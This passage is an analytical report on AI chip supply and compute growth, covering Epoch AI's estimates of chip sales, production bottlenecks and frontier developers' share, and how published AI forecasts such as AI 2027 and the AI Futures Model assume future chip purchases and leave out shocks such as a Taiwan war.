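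Epoch AI counts each operation in proportion to its number of bits, so a switch to lower precision does not by itself raise the 1.49 average. A developer that moves from 16-bit to 8-bit training can therefore get a larger gain in FLOP per dollar than the average. The average also mixes two kinds of price. Google's TPU v6e appears to give nearly six times as much performance per dollar as an H100, but Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and the H100 at what Nvidia charges customers.

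Training costs can rise without more chip purchases. They depend on the number of chips, the length of the run and the price of each chip. The number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, run length grew 1.53-fold, and Nvidia's release prices grew 1.15-fold, doubling about every five years. Together, these multiply to cost growth of about threefold a year, which is between the older estimate and the newer one. Over a third of that growth comes from longer runs, which cost more because they occupy the same chips for more months.

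### Which factors need new chips

| Factor | Growth per year | Dependence on new chips | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 | Dependent | Developers can reassign chips from other work, but only until they run out |
| Run length | 1.4–1.5 | Independent | Longer runs use the same chips, up to about nine months to a year |
| Speed per chip at the same precision | about 1.3 | Dependent | An installed chip's peak speed is fixed |
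| Lower precision | about 1.2 | Partly dependent | Installed chips gain only from formats they already support |
| Utilization | about 1.1 | Independent | Better software can keep installed chips busier, up to 100% of peak |
| Training cost | 3.5 | Partly dependent | It rises with chip purchases and also with longer runs |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 | Dependent | Nearly all the gain comes from newer models |

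## How many new chips are made, and how developers outgrow the supply

Most of the growth in training compute depends on new chips, but chip supply has grown more slowly. The computing power that chip companies sell each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, while frontier training compute has risen fivefold a year since 2020. Longer training runs account for part of the difference. Leading developers have also taken a growing share of the world's chips, but that share can't keep growing once they have nearly all of them.

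### Sales and stock

Epoch AI estimates chip sales mainly from company accounts. Nvidia does not regularly publish how many chips of each type it sells, so Epoch AI splits the company's revenue among chip types and divides by estimated prices. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's revenue from computing products at $11.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023, $38.9 billion the next year and $102.3 billion the year after. The estimates are most reliable for Nvidia, because they can be checked against some shipment totals the company has disclosed, and least reliable for Amazon's Trainium. For most chips, the 90% interval runs from about two-thirds of Epoch AI's central estimate to about 1.5 times that estimate.

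Growth was much faster in 2023, when the quarterly total rose about sixfold. Epoch AI's chip-by-chip figures from January 2026 add up to roughly 90,000 H100e for the last quarter of 2022 and 530,000 a year later, after Nvidia switched most of its production to the H100. In early 2024, with AMD, Amazon and Huawei added to the data, the quarterly total was about 920,000. By the last quarter of 2025 it had reached 4.5 million, including 2.96 million from Nvidia and 976,000 from Google, according to Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. That is a fivefold rise in seven quarters, or 2.5-fold a year.

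Spending data point to the same rate. The hyperscalers, the few companies that build most of the world's large data centres, have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. Performance per dollar has been rising 1.49-fold a year, so each year's spending buys about 2.5 times as much computing power as the previous year's.

Growth may have slowed a little further since 2024, but Epoch AI finds the evidence statistically insignificant. Any slowdown could reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had booked no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026. A new generation can raise the total quickly, as Google's chips show. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. These amounted to 2 million H100e, double the previous quarter's total, although the number of chips rose only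 65%.

The roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were three times the total of a year earlier, so about two thirds of that computing power was less than a year old. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year from their level at the end of 2025, they would add about 33 million H100e during 2026. The cumulative total would then be roughly 42 million at the end of September and 53 million at the end of December. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, which fits that projection. The stock is no longer tripling each year because, when sales grow at a steady rate, the growth of the stock approaches that rate, here 2.5-fold a year.

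### How a chip gets made

An AI chip begins as a silicon wafer in a fabrication plant, or fab. Lithography machines use light to project circuit patterns onto the wafer, layer by layer, to form the logic dies that do the arithmetic. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light and come from the Dutch company ASML. The Taiwanese company TSMC accounts for about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication. It makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, according to Epoch AI.

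High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory dies, supplies data fast enough to keep the logic dies busy. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM in quantity. TSMC then places the logic and the memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging can't fit enough connections between them. This packaging step, called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), takes place about eight weeks before shipment.

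Delivered chips still need a data centre with electricity, cooling and network links. Epoch AI allows six weeks to six months for installation, so the logic dies in a chip that enters use today are about five to ten months old.

A shortage at any of these steps limits how many chips can be made, and the tightest step has changed over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks how much of each component goes to the four largest American designers of AI chips: Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. In late 2024 and early 2025, they took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output, which made packaging the main limit. TSMC responded by expanding its CoWoS capacity from around 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. The four designers still take 80–85% of that capacity, but packaging now limits them less.

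Memory became the main limit on chip production during 2025. Newer chips carry more of it, and Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the H200. The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Epoch AI calculates that memory's share of component spending rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. All three memory suppliers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI reports that the shortage will probably last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and lithography machines.

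Logic wafers have been easier to get. The four designers used only about 12% of advanced logic output in 2025, or some 400,000 wafers. Chips for phones, personal computers and network equipment are made on the same production lines, so an AI chip designer that wants more wafers can outbid a phone maker without waiting for a new fab. But if AI chip designers doubled their wafer orders every year while total capacity stayed flat, they would need about half of that capacity after two years and nearly all of it after three. Epoch AI expects logic to become a more serious limit over the next few years, partly because Nvidia's Rubin chips move to TSMC's newer 3-nanometre process.

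It is harder to tell how much power and buildings constrain supply. AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A data centre draws about twice the rated power of its AI chips, because servers, networks and cooling need power too. A one-gigawatt site takes about 2.1 years to build. Even so, Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, faster than chip sales have grown. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install hardware in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. Delivered chips would probably have waited longer if buildings or power had been the tightest limit, although CoreWeave is only one company and other operators or regions may have had more trouble. On the evidence available in 2026, memory is the most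 likely limit on new supply, followed by logic wafers.

### How long expansion takes

A developer that wants a little more compute can get it almost at once, but one that wants far more has to wait for construction. In an analysis based on figures from mid-2025, Epoch AI matched the size of a developer's compute investment to the step that would hold it up:

| Investment in compute | What the developer has to wait for | Lead time |
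|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | About zero |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade of an existing fab | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new leading-edge fab | 4–5 years |

The fab upgrade takes two years because ASML needs 12 to 18 months to deliver its machines, and the fab then has to install them and learn to reduce the number of faulty chips it makes. A new fab also needs a building, and TSMC's plant in Arizona was expected to take about three years to build. Permits and preparation can add more time.

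Epoch AI concluded that, as a rule of thumb, every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. It argued that these delays would slow investment as well as construction. Nobody knows how much money larger AI systems will earn, so investors prefer to see the returns from one expansion before paying for the next, and longer lead times delay those returns. OpenAI's stock of compute was then worth over $15 billion and growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have reached a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI expected the delays to push that back to about 2035.

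So far, the slowdown has not appeared in OpenAI's spending. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Some individual projects have also moved faster than is typical. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis gave a date of late 2029 or 2030 for Meta's Hyperion site, but its dashboard now shows the site reaching 3.7 million H100e by January 2028, although the two dates may refer to different stages of construction. Epoch AI also acknowledged that the added delay could be as short as four months per tenfold increase.

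These exceptions are all data centres, and fabs are harder to build quickly. A company that opens a fab in late 2026 after a lead time of four to five years decided to build it before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Much of the growth in AI chips since then must therefore have come from upgrades and from capacity that other products would have used. OpenAI could triple its spending in a year because it rents chips that cloud companies had already ordered, so its growth doesn't show that the whole industry could expand as fast.

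### A growing share for a few developers

The world's chips serve many users besides the frontier developers. Social networks use them to choose which posts and advertisements to show, and smaller companies use them to run open-weight models, which anyone can download. Others use them for AI work on images, biology or robotics. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half.

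In September, Epoch AI published estimates for each of the five. The last column assumes a three-month installation time, and so a running stock of 16 million H100e:

| Developer | H100e in use, end of 2025 (90% interval) | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | 7% |
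| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | 6% |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | 4% |
| All five | 6.1 million | 38% |

If chips took six months to install, fewer would have been running, and the five developers would have had about half of the total, with OpenAI and Anthropic together having 24%. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain because both labs share chips with the rest of their companies. Google, for example, assigns about half of its machine-learning compute to its cloud business.

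Epoch AI's central estimates put OpenAI and Anthropic together at about 595,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and 2.93 million a year later. Their total grew nearly fivefold while the world's stock tripled, so their share of all chips sold rose from about 9% to 15%.

Training compute can outgrow chip supply if a developer's computing power grows faster than the world's stock or if its training runs get longer. If a developer's computing power grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did, and each final run uses the same fraction of its chips but lasts 1.4 times longer every year, its training compute grows 5.6-fold a year. That is slightly faster than the fivefold trend. If its computing power only tripled each year, as the world's stock did in 2025, its training compute would grow 4.2-fold a year. The comparison with the fivefold trend is loose, because that trend goes back to 2020 and there are no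 comparable figures for developers' chips before 2023.

Both companies rent almost all their compute, so they can also take over chips that are already running. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on all its compute in 2025. It could afford this because its annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI thinks the two companies are the most likely cause of the year's tight supply and of a rise of about 30% in hourly GPU rental prices.

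Their share probably rose again during 2026. Some analysts expected each company to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year, which Epoch AI estimates would roughly quadruple their computing power again. If that happened while the world's stock of running chips grew to about 42 million H100e, the two companies would finish the year with 28% of it, up from 18% a year earlier.

### How long the headroom lasts

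Epoch AI uses a simple example to show how quickly the remaining headroom could disappear. Two developers start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year, while the world's stock triples. Their share after t years is

20% × (4/3)^t

It grows by a third each year, so it doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% in the fifth. The share of new chips they need rises even faster. The table sets the world's starting stock at 1 and assumes that other users keep the chips they have:

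| Year | World stock | The two developers' stock | Share of stock | Share of that year's new chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 20% | – |
| 1 | 3 | 0.8 | 27% | 30% |
| 2 | 9 | 3.2 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 27 | 12.8 | 47% | 53% |
| 4 | 81 | 51.2 | 63% | 71% |
| 5 | 243 | 204.8 | 84% | 95% |

In the sixth year, the developers would need more chips than exist. They would have trouble getting enough well before that, since by the fourth year they would have to outbid everyone else for about 70% of all new chips. Google and Meta are among the largest buyers and need chips to train their own frontier models.

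The example also assumes generous growth in the world's stock of chips. If the stock tripled every year for five years, it would grow from 16 million H100e to 3.9 billion. Nvidia's GB200 chips provide 1.2 million H100e per gigawatt, and at that efficiency the stock would need over 3,000 gigawatts. Even if chips became ten times as efficient by then, it would need more than 300 gigawatts, compared with the tens of gigawatts that AI draws now.

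Developers would run out of headroom much sooner if the stock of chips grew more slowly. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, developers who quadruple their compute each year double their share of the stock in a year and a half and reach 80% in three years. If the developers also slow to threefold growth a year, reaching 80% takes seven and a half years. Counting all five leading developers also brings the limit closer, because together they start with about 40%. At Epoch AI's original rates, they would hold 80% after two and a half years.

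The chip analyst Dylan Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to have most of the world's compute by 2028, according to the newsletter The Signal. That fits the case in which their compute quadruples and the world's grows 2.5-fold, which takes them past half in early 2028. Suppliers are preparing for growth on a similar scale. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has partnered with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to enable more than 20 gigawatts by the end of 2028 for OpenAI and Anthropic, which together had about 3.3 gigawatts at the end of 2025. But by June 2026, Broadcom had closed only the first part of the financing, $35 billion for one gigawatt. At that price, 20 gigawatts would cost $700 billion.

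### What continued growth would cost

Once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world's stock. Keeping up fourfold annual growth would then require the stock to quadruple every year, so the number of new chips made each year, measured in H100 equivalents, would also have to quadruple. If performance per dollar keeps rising 1.49-fold a year, spending on new chips has to grow about 2.7-fold a year. If it rises by 30% a year, which Epoch AI treats as the historical norm, spending has to roughly triple each year.

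Capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output and about 3% of America's. If it were $1 trillion in 2027 and then grew 2.7-fold a year, it would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, more than a sixth of the world's current output. Even if spending only doubled each year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030.

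The companies paying for the current expansion are spending nearly all the cash their businesses generate. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. After that, they would need savings, loans or outside investors even to sustain growth of 70% a year.

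If AI systems did enough valuable work to make the whole economy grow much faster, a trillion dollars would become a smaller share of output, and investors would have good reason to spend many trillions. Epoch AI thinks fourfold growth would be feasible only in that case. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold in 2025 and even faster in early 2026, which shows that customers will pay for more AI. But at a reported $45 billion a year in May 2026, that revenue was still less than a twentieth of the industry's capital spending, and a company can grow that fast by taking business from others, without the whole economy growing any faster.

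Some economic models imply that investors should not wait for proof that AI will pay off. In one, called GATE, the best policy is to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately. Epoch AI calls that result dubious because the returns are so uncertain and a mistake on that scale would be so expensive. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. If investors held off until they saw the economic boom, they would then have to wait about two years for upgraded fabs, or four to five for new ones.

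## What published forecasts assume about future chip purchases

Some forecasters of AI progress state how much compute will exist each year and derive progress from that, so readers can check or replace the figure. Others extend a trend in AI capabilities without mentioning chips, even though developers bought more chips every year while that trend formed. Most forecasters who state a compute path assume slower growth than the fivefold trend in training compute, and none assumes a sudden stop in the central case.

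### Forecasts that started from the brain

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI, meaning one with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. She then projected when a developer could afford that much, allowing for better algorithms. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a post by the non-profit AI Futures Project that compares its forecasting method with earlier ones, gives the median date in her "biological anchors" report as 2050.

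Cotra modeled chip purchases as spending. She assumed that the largest training run would cost about $1 billion in 2025 and that this budget would double every two years until it reached 1% of US GDP. She also assumed that compute per dollar would double about every two and a half years. Under these assumptions, training compute grows about 1.9-fold a year after 2025.

Her 2025 budget of $1 billion was close, at roughly twice Epoch AI's estimate of about $500 million for Grok 4. The growth she assumed after that now looks far too slow. Doubling every two years, her budget would reach just under $6 billion in 2030. If training costs instead grew 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's $500 million, the rate Epoch AI gives, they would reach about $260 billion.

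Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model kept Cotra's approach but also accounted for AI systems speeding up AI research. With his settings, it predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything, in 2040. Compute and algorithms both improved faster than he expected. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that the same model gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s when run with newer data. Forecasters can be wrong about chip purchases in either direction, but the best-known early errors were underestimates.

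Epoch AI's 2023 Direct Approach model based its estimate on language models rather than the human brain. It estimated how much training compute a model would need to write long passages that are hard to tell from a person's. Spending was again an explicit input, and users could change both its growth rate and its ceiling, which was set as a share of economic output. They could enter slow growth, but the model had no setting for a year in which nobody could buy chips.

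### Epoch AI's forecasts to 2030

Epoch AI's 2024 report *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* took fourfold annual growth in training compute as the trend and asked whether anything physical would break it. For each of four constraints it estimated the largest training run that would be possible by 2030:

| Constraint | Largest possible run by 2030, central estimate |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
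| Chip production | 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Training data | 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Latency (steps that a run has to do one after another) | 3 × 10³¹ FLOP |

All four estimates are uncertain by a factor of several or more. The lowest, for power, is about 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, so Epoch AI concluded that the trend could probably continue to the end of the decade.

The chip ceiling corresponds to about 100 million H100e working on a single model. At 40% utilization, they would take about nine months to perform 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The world had bought about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, so the ceiling depends on several more years of rapid growth in chip production. It is what factories could supply if buyers kept paying, and it would be much lower if they stopped early.

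Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) describes what would happen if current trends continued, whereas Epoch's earlier work estimated what was possible. It projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025, which is again about fourfold growth a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Starting from Grok 4, a thousandfold increase gives 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is below the 2024 ceiling for chips but more than twice the central estimate for power, so reaching it would require either much more power than the central estimate or training spread across many sites.

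*AI in 2030* states that its forecast depends on continued investment. Epoch AI argues that AI companies whose revenue triples each year would be earning hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, which could justify training runs of that size. It also lists the most credible reasons growth could depart from the trend: a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, a shortage of chips or energy, or the automation of AI research. A war that closed chip plants would count as a shortage of chips, but the list gives no probabilities. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also makes continued growth in compute conditional on continued investment.

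Spending kept rising in 2026, but so far it has not led to a known training run larger than Grok 4. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives another reason against simply extending the trend.

### AI 2027 and the world's stock of chips

AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has the most detailed published path for chip supply. In it, AI companies automate their own research during 2027. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimated how many chips those companies would have and projected that the world's stock would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027.

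Dean estimated this figure from chip supply. He assumed that chips would become 1.35 times as efficient each year, in line with Epoch AI's historical trend, and that factories would produce 1.65 times as much total chip area each year. These multiply to about 2.2. To get the 1.65, he expected capacity for both advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory to double every year, then divided that growth by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. He thought the supply of logic wafers would not limit production before the end of 2027.

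The table compares his path with Epoch AI's estimates. The figures for 2026 and 2027 assume that sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, and the last column assumes that chips take three months to install.

| End of year | AI 2027 path (H100e) | Sold to date, Epoch AI | Running, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 million | about 7 million | – |
| 2025 | 18 million | about 20 million | about 16 million |
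| 2026 | 40 million | about 53 million (projected) | about 42 million (projected) |
| 2027 | 100 million | about 135 million (projected) | about 107 million (projected) |

By this comparison, the forecast has held up well and was, if anything, slightly low. It fit well at the end of 2025 partly because two errors cancelled out. Dean started with more chips than Epoch AI later counted for 2024, and he projected that the stock would grow 2.1-fold in 2025, when it roughly tripled. He projected that annual production would grow 2.2- to 2.4-fold, close to the 2.5-fold growth in quarterly sales that Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026.

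Dean measures chips by total processing performance, a measure from American export rules that multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16 gets the same score either way, so for most recent chips his unit matches Epoch AI's. But he counts every chip with at least about a quarter of an H100's performance, whoever made it, while Epoch AI tracks only five designers, with data beginning in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The older and rarer chips Epoch AI leaves out would add little to the total, because most of it comes from the last two years of shipments.

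A larger difference is whether the totals include chips that are not yet running. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes its totals as chips sold or delivered, while Dean describes his as compute available. If installation takes six months instead of three, the stock running at the end of 2025 was a third smaller than he projected, and the projection for the end of 2027 falls to about 85 million. Whether AI 2027 was too high or too low therefore depends on the definition, but it is not far off under either one.

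Dean's forecast of the leading developer's compute was also close. He expected the developer's share of the world's chips to grow about 1.5-fold a year. Because the total stock was also growing, this meant its own compute would grow 3.4-fold a year. For the training run that started in mid-2025, he expected the leader to have 9% of 18 million H100e, or about 1.6 million. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI had 1.74 million at the end of that year.

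Dean's forecast of training compute was less accurate than his forecast of chip supply. He projected a run of 10²⁷ FLOP ending in May 2025 and one of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP ending in February 2026, but the largest run with a published estimate in 2025 was Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. One reason may be his assumption that the leading company would use 40% of its compute for training runs. Final runs for released models accounted for only about 7% of OpenAI's cloud spending in 2024. The two shares are not directly comparable, because Dean's 40% also covers attempts that never became products, but the gap is wide enough to show that a correct forecast of chip supply does not guarantee a correct forecast of training compute.

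AI 2027 also ends just before growth in chip supply would slow under its own assumptions. Dean estimated that AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's two most advanced production lines in 2023, and he expected them to need up to about 40% by 2027. After that, he expected wafers to become scarce and growth in chip production to drop from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. With the same efficiency gains, new supply would then grow only about 1.7-fold a year, so AI 2027 does not support extending its 2.25-fold rate past 2027.

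### Straight lines through time horizons

Forecasters can extend METR's time-horizon trend without projecting future chip purchases. METR found that time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and extending that trend gives a date for any chosen horizon. But *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) points out that growth in compute over the same years arguably drove the trend.

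A little algebra shows where the assumption enters. Suppose the time horizon depends on effective compute, and that each doubling of effective compute multiplies the horizon by a fixed amount. Then

horizon doublings per year = k × (training-compute doublings per year + efficiency doublings per year)

where k is a constant. If training compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms add a factor of three, effective compute grows 15-fold, or 3.9 doublings. A seven-month doubling time means 1.7 horizon doublings a year, so k is about 0.44. The horizon then doubles each time effective compute grows about fivefold. Training compute supplies about 59% of that growth on a logarithmic scale, and algorithms supply the rest.

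A forecast that extends a trend in a straight line over calendar time assumes that compute and the other sources of progress will together contribute at a constant rate. This requires either that compute keep growing at its old rate or that something else speed up by exactly enough to make up for any slowdown. Stating the forecast in months hides this assumption.

Algorithmic progress may also depend on chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* treats experiment compute as the input to algorithmic progress, so a chip shortage slows algorithmic progress as well as compute growth. This assumption, which the paper acknowledges is contestable, rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI methods faster and faster without additional compute.

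The time horizon began to grow faster in 2024, although growth in the largest known training runs did not speed up. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, suggested that the cause was the rapid growth of reinforcement learning. He expected the trend to slow once reinforcement learning took up most of each training run, but by April 2026 it had not slowed. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months. Time horizons can evidently outpace the growth of the largest training runs for a couple of years, so the simple formula is a poor guide to short periods. These data do not show that time horizons could keep rising at that rate with no new chips.

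Other straight-line methods also assume that chip supply will keep growing at its recent pace. In August 2026, Kokotajlo used a simple one to project coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. He put the uplift at 2 and assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. At that rate, the uplift reaches 20, the level he associates with full automation of coding, in about 21 months. If chip supply stays on its recent path, the world's stock of chips would grow about fivefold in that time. The five-month estimate comes from a period in which the stock was growing about that fast.

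### Compute as an input in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project built its model, published in December 2025, partly because METR's extrapolation does not account for changes in the growth of compute or labour. The project sees a significant chance that growth will soon slow because of limits on chip production, investment, hiring or energy. Its model therefore converts METR's trend over time into a trend against effective compute, then extends it to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need. An automated coder is an AI that a leading AI company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The forecast date then depends on how quickly effective compute reaches that level.

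Chip supply affects the model's forecasts in two ways. More training compute raises effective compute directly, and more experiment compute lets researchers find better methods sooner. The user has to supply projections of both. According to a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, the model assumes that growth in compute and human labour slows over time, which makes its projections more cautious than a straight-line extrapolation. They may be too cautious in one respect, because the model leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up chip design and production.

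With median settings, the project's forecast date for a superhuman coder, a more demanding milestone from AI 2027, is about five years later than in its earlier model. The project attributes about one of those years to slower growth in compute and labour, and about another to including experiment compute at all. Most of the remaining three came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated.

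The project shortened its forecasts three times in 2026, but not because of new evidence on chips. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and all four reasons given concerned time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added coding uplift and company revenue as ways to estimate the effective compute that an automated coder needs. It still used the December paths for compute and labour. Halstead wrote that he now expected more capital spending than he had in December, so an updated path would probably have brought the dates forward.

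The August update also graded AI 2027 and found that progress was about 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. A global chip shortage is unlikely to explain the difference, since the world's stock of chips was close to the projected path.

In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the project's dates much earlier in response to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. All of the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher, a system that could replace a company's whole research staff, in 2027. One of their simple methods extends the recent pace in a straight line and gives July or September. This method relies on the same implicit assumption about inputs as the time-horizon line, but the assumption has to hold for less than a year.

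### Shocks the forecasts leave out

In all of these forecasts, compute growth slows gradually, if at all. In the LessWrong post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, Sosis criticises forecasters for leaving out sudden shocks without saying so, such as a war over Taiwan, where TSMC is based. In AI 2027, China considers invading or blockading Taiwan, but only in response to America's lead in compute. Sosis thinks there is a decent chance of a conflict for unrelated reasons, before either government sees AI as decisive.

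He accepts that the omission made sense when many forecasters expected AI to take off in about 2027. Some of them later moved their dates into the 2030s, so their forecasts then covered years in which a war might happen. The AI Futures Project's overall forecasts, which were supposed to include adjustments for factors outside the model, did not mention a conflict.

Sosis calls it perfectly reasonable to build a model without shocks such as a war, provided that the forecaster says so and ideally estimates how likely they are. This is the right standard. A forecast that is conditional on chips continuing to arrive can be useful and correct even if a war then stops them, because readers can combine it with their own estimate of the risk. To do that, they need to know whether the forecaster has already included that risk.

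The AI Futures Project's practice supported Sosis's complaint. Its supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but the forecasters later acknowledged that they had given this little thought and that some had assumed the opposite. The project has since stated a condition, as Sosis asked. Since August 2026 it has forecast what happens if AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, for example without government intervention to slow it. The November forecasts assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Both conditions exclude a regulatory pause, but it is unclear whether either excludes a war, which was Sosis's example. A war might lower the fastest feasible pace, and nobody would start one in order to slow AI.

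The size of the correction depends on the date. Halstead gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. If there is a 20% chance of a chip shock early enough to matter, and it would cut his 60% to 30%, the combined probability is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30%, or 54%. These inputs are illustrative, but the resulting six-percentage-point correction is smaller than the ten points Halstead had already taken off the model's output for other reasons.

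Short timelines leave even less time for a supply shock. When Sosis wrote, traders on the prediction market Manifold gave about a 22% chance of an invasion of Taiwan by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. He thought the first figure was a bit high, and neither includes a blockade. Chips also take months to finish and install, so a halt to production in early 2027 would barely change the compute available for a milestone that summer. Kokotajlo objected that Sosis's post made his own forecast dates look later than they were, and Sosis added a note that readers who confidently expect superintelligence before 2030 should give the argument less weight.

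That reply is stronger for the early years of a forecast than for the later ones, because the chance of an interruption grows with the length of the period. Even a forecaster who expects success in 2027 usually gives some probability to much later dates. In December 2025, Eli Lifland's median for an automated coder was mid-2032, and he gave a 10% chance that it would come after 2085.

| Forecast | Assumed growth | Period | Treatment of interruptions |
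|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, biological anchors (2020) | Input: spending doubles every two years, so training compute grows about 1.9-fold a year | From 2025 until spending reaches 1% of American output | None; growth slows at the spending ceiling |
| Epoch AI, Direct Approach (2023) | Input: spending growth that users can change | Until spending reaches a set share of economic output | None |
| Epoch AI, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) | Trend tested: training compute grows fourfold a year | To 2030 | Physical ceilings, no sudden stop |
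| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030* (2025) | Extrapolation: 1,000-fold growth in training compute, about fourfold a year | 2025–2030 | Names investor sentiment, regulation and supply shortages as risks |
| AI 2027, Dean (2025) | Input: world stock grows 2.25-fold a year and the leader's compute 3.4-fold | March 2025 to December 2027 | Supply limits, with slower growth after 2027; no sudden stop |
| Time-horizon extrapolation | Implicit: compute and other inputs keep their past growth | As far as the line extends | None |
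| AI Futures Model (2025–2026) | Input: compute growth that gradually slows | Into the 2050s and beyond | Excludes deliberate slowdowns since August 2026; war not specified |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Continued growth | To 2030 | Conditional on continued investment |

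## What installed capacity can still do when new chips stop arriving

If new chips stopped arriving, the equivalent of 20 million H100s that chip companies had sold by the end of 2025 could still perform about 2.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP a year at 40% utilization, enough for 500 training runs the size of Grok 4's. The size of the largest future run would depend on how fast those chips wear out and how many of them one developer can use at once.

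### Three paths for the stock

The stock of chips changes from year to year according to a simple equation:

next year's stock = this year's stock × (1 − loss rate) + new supply

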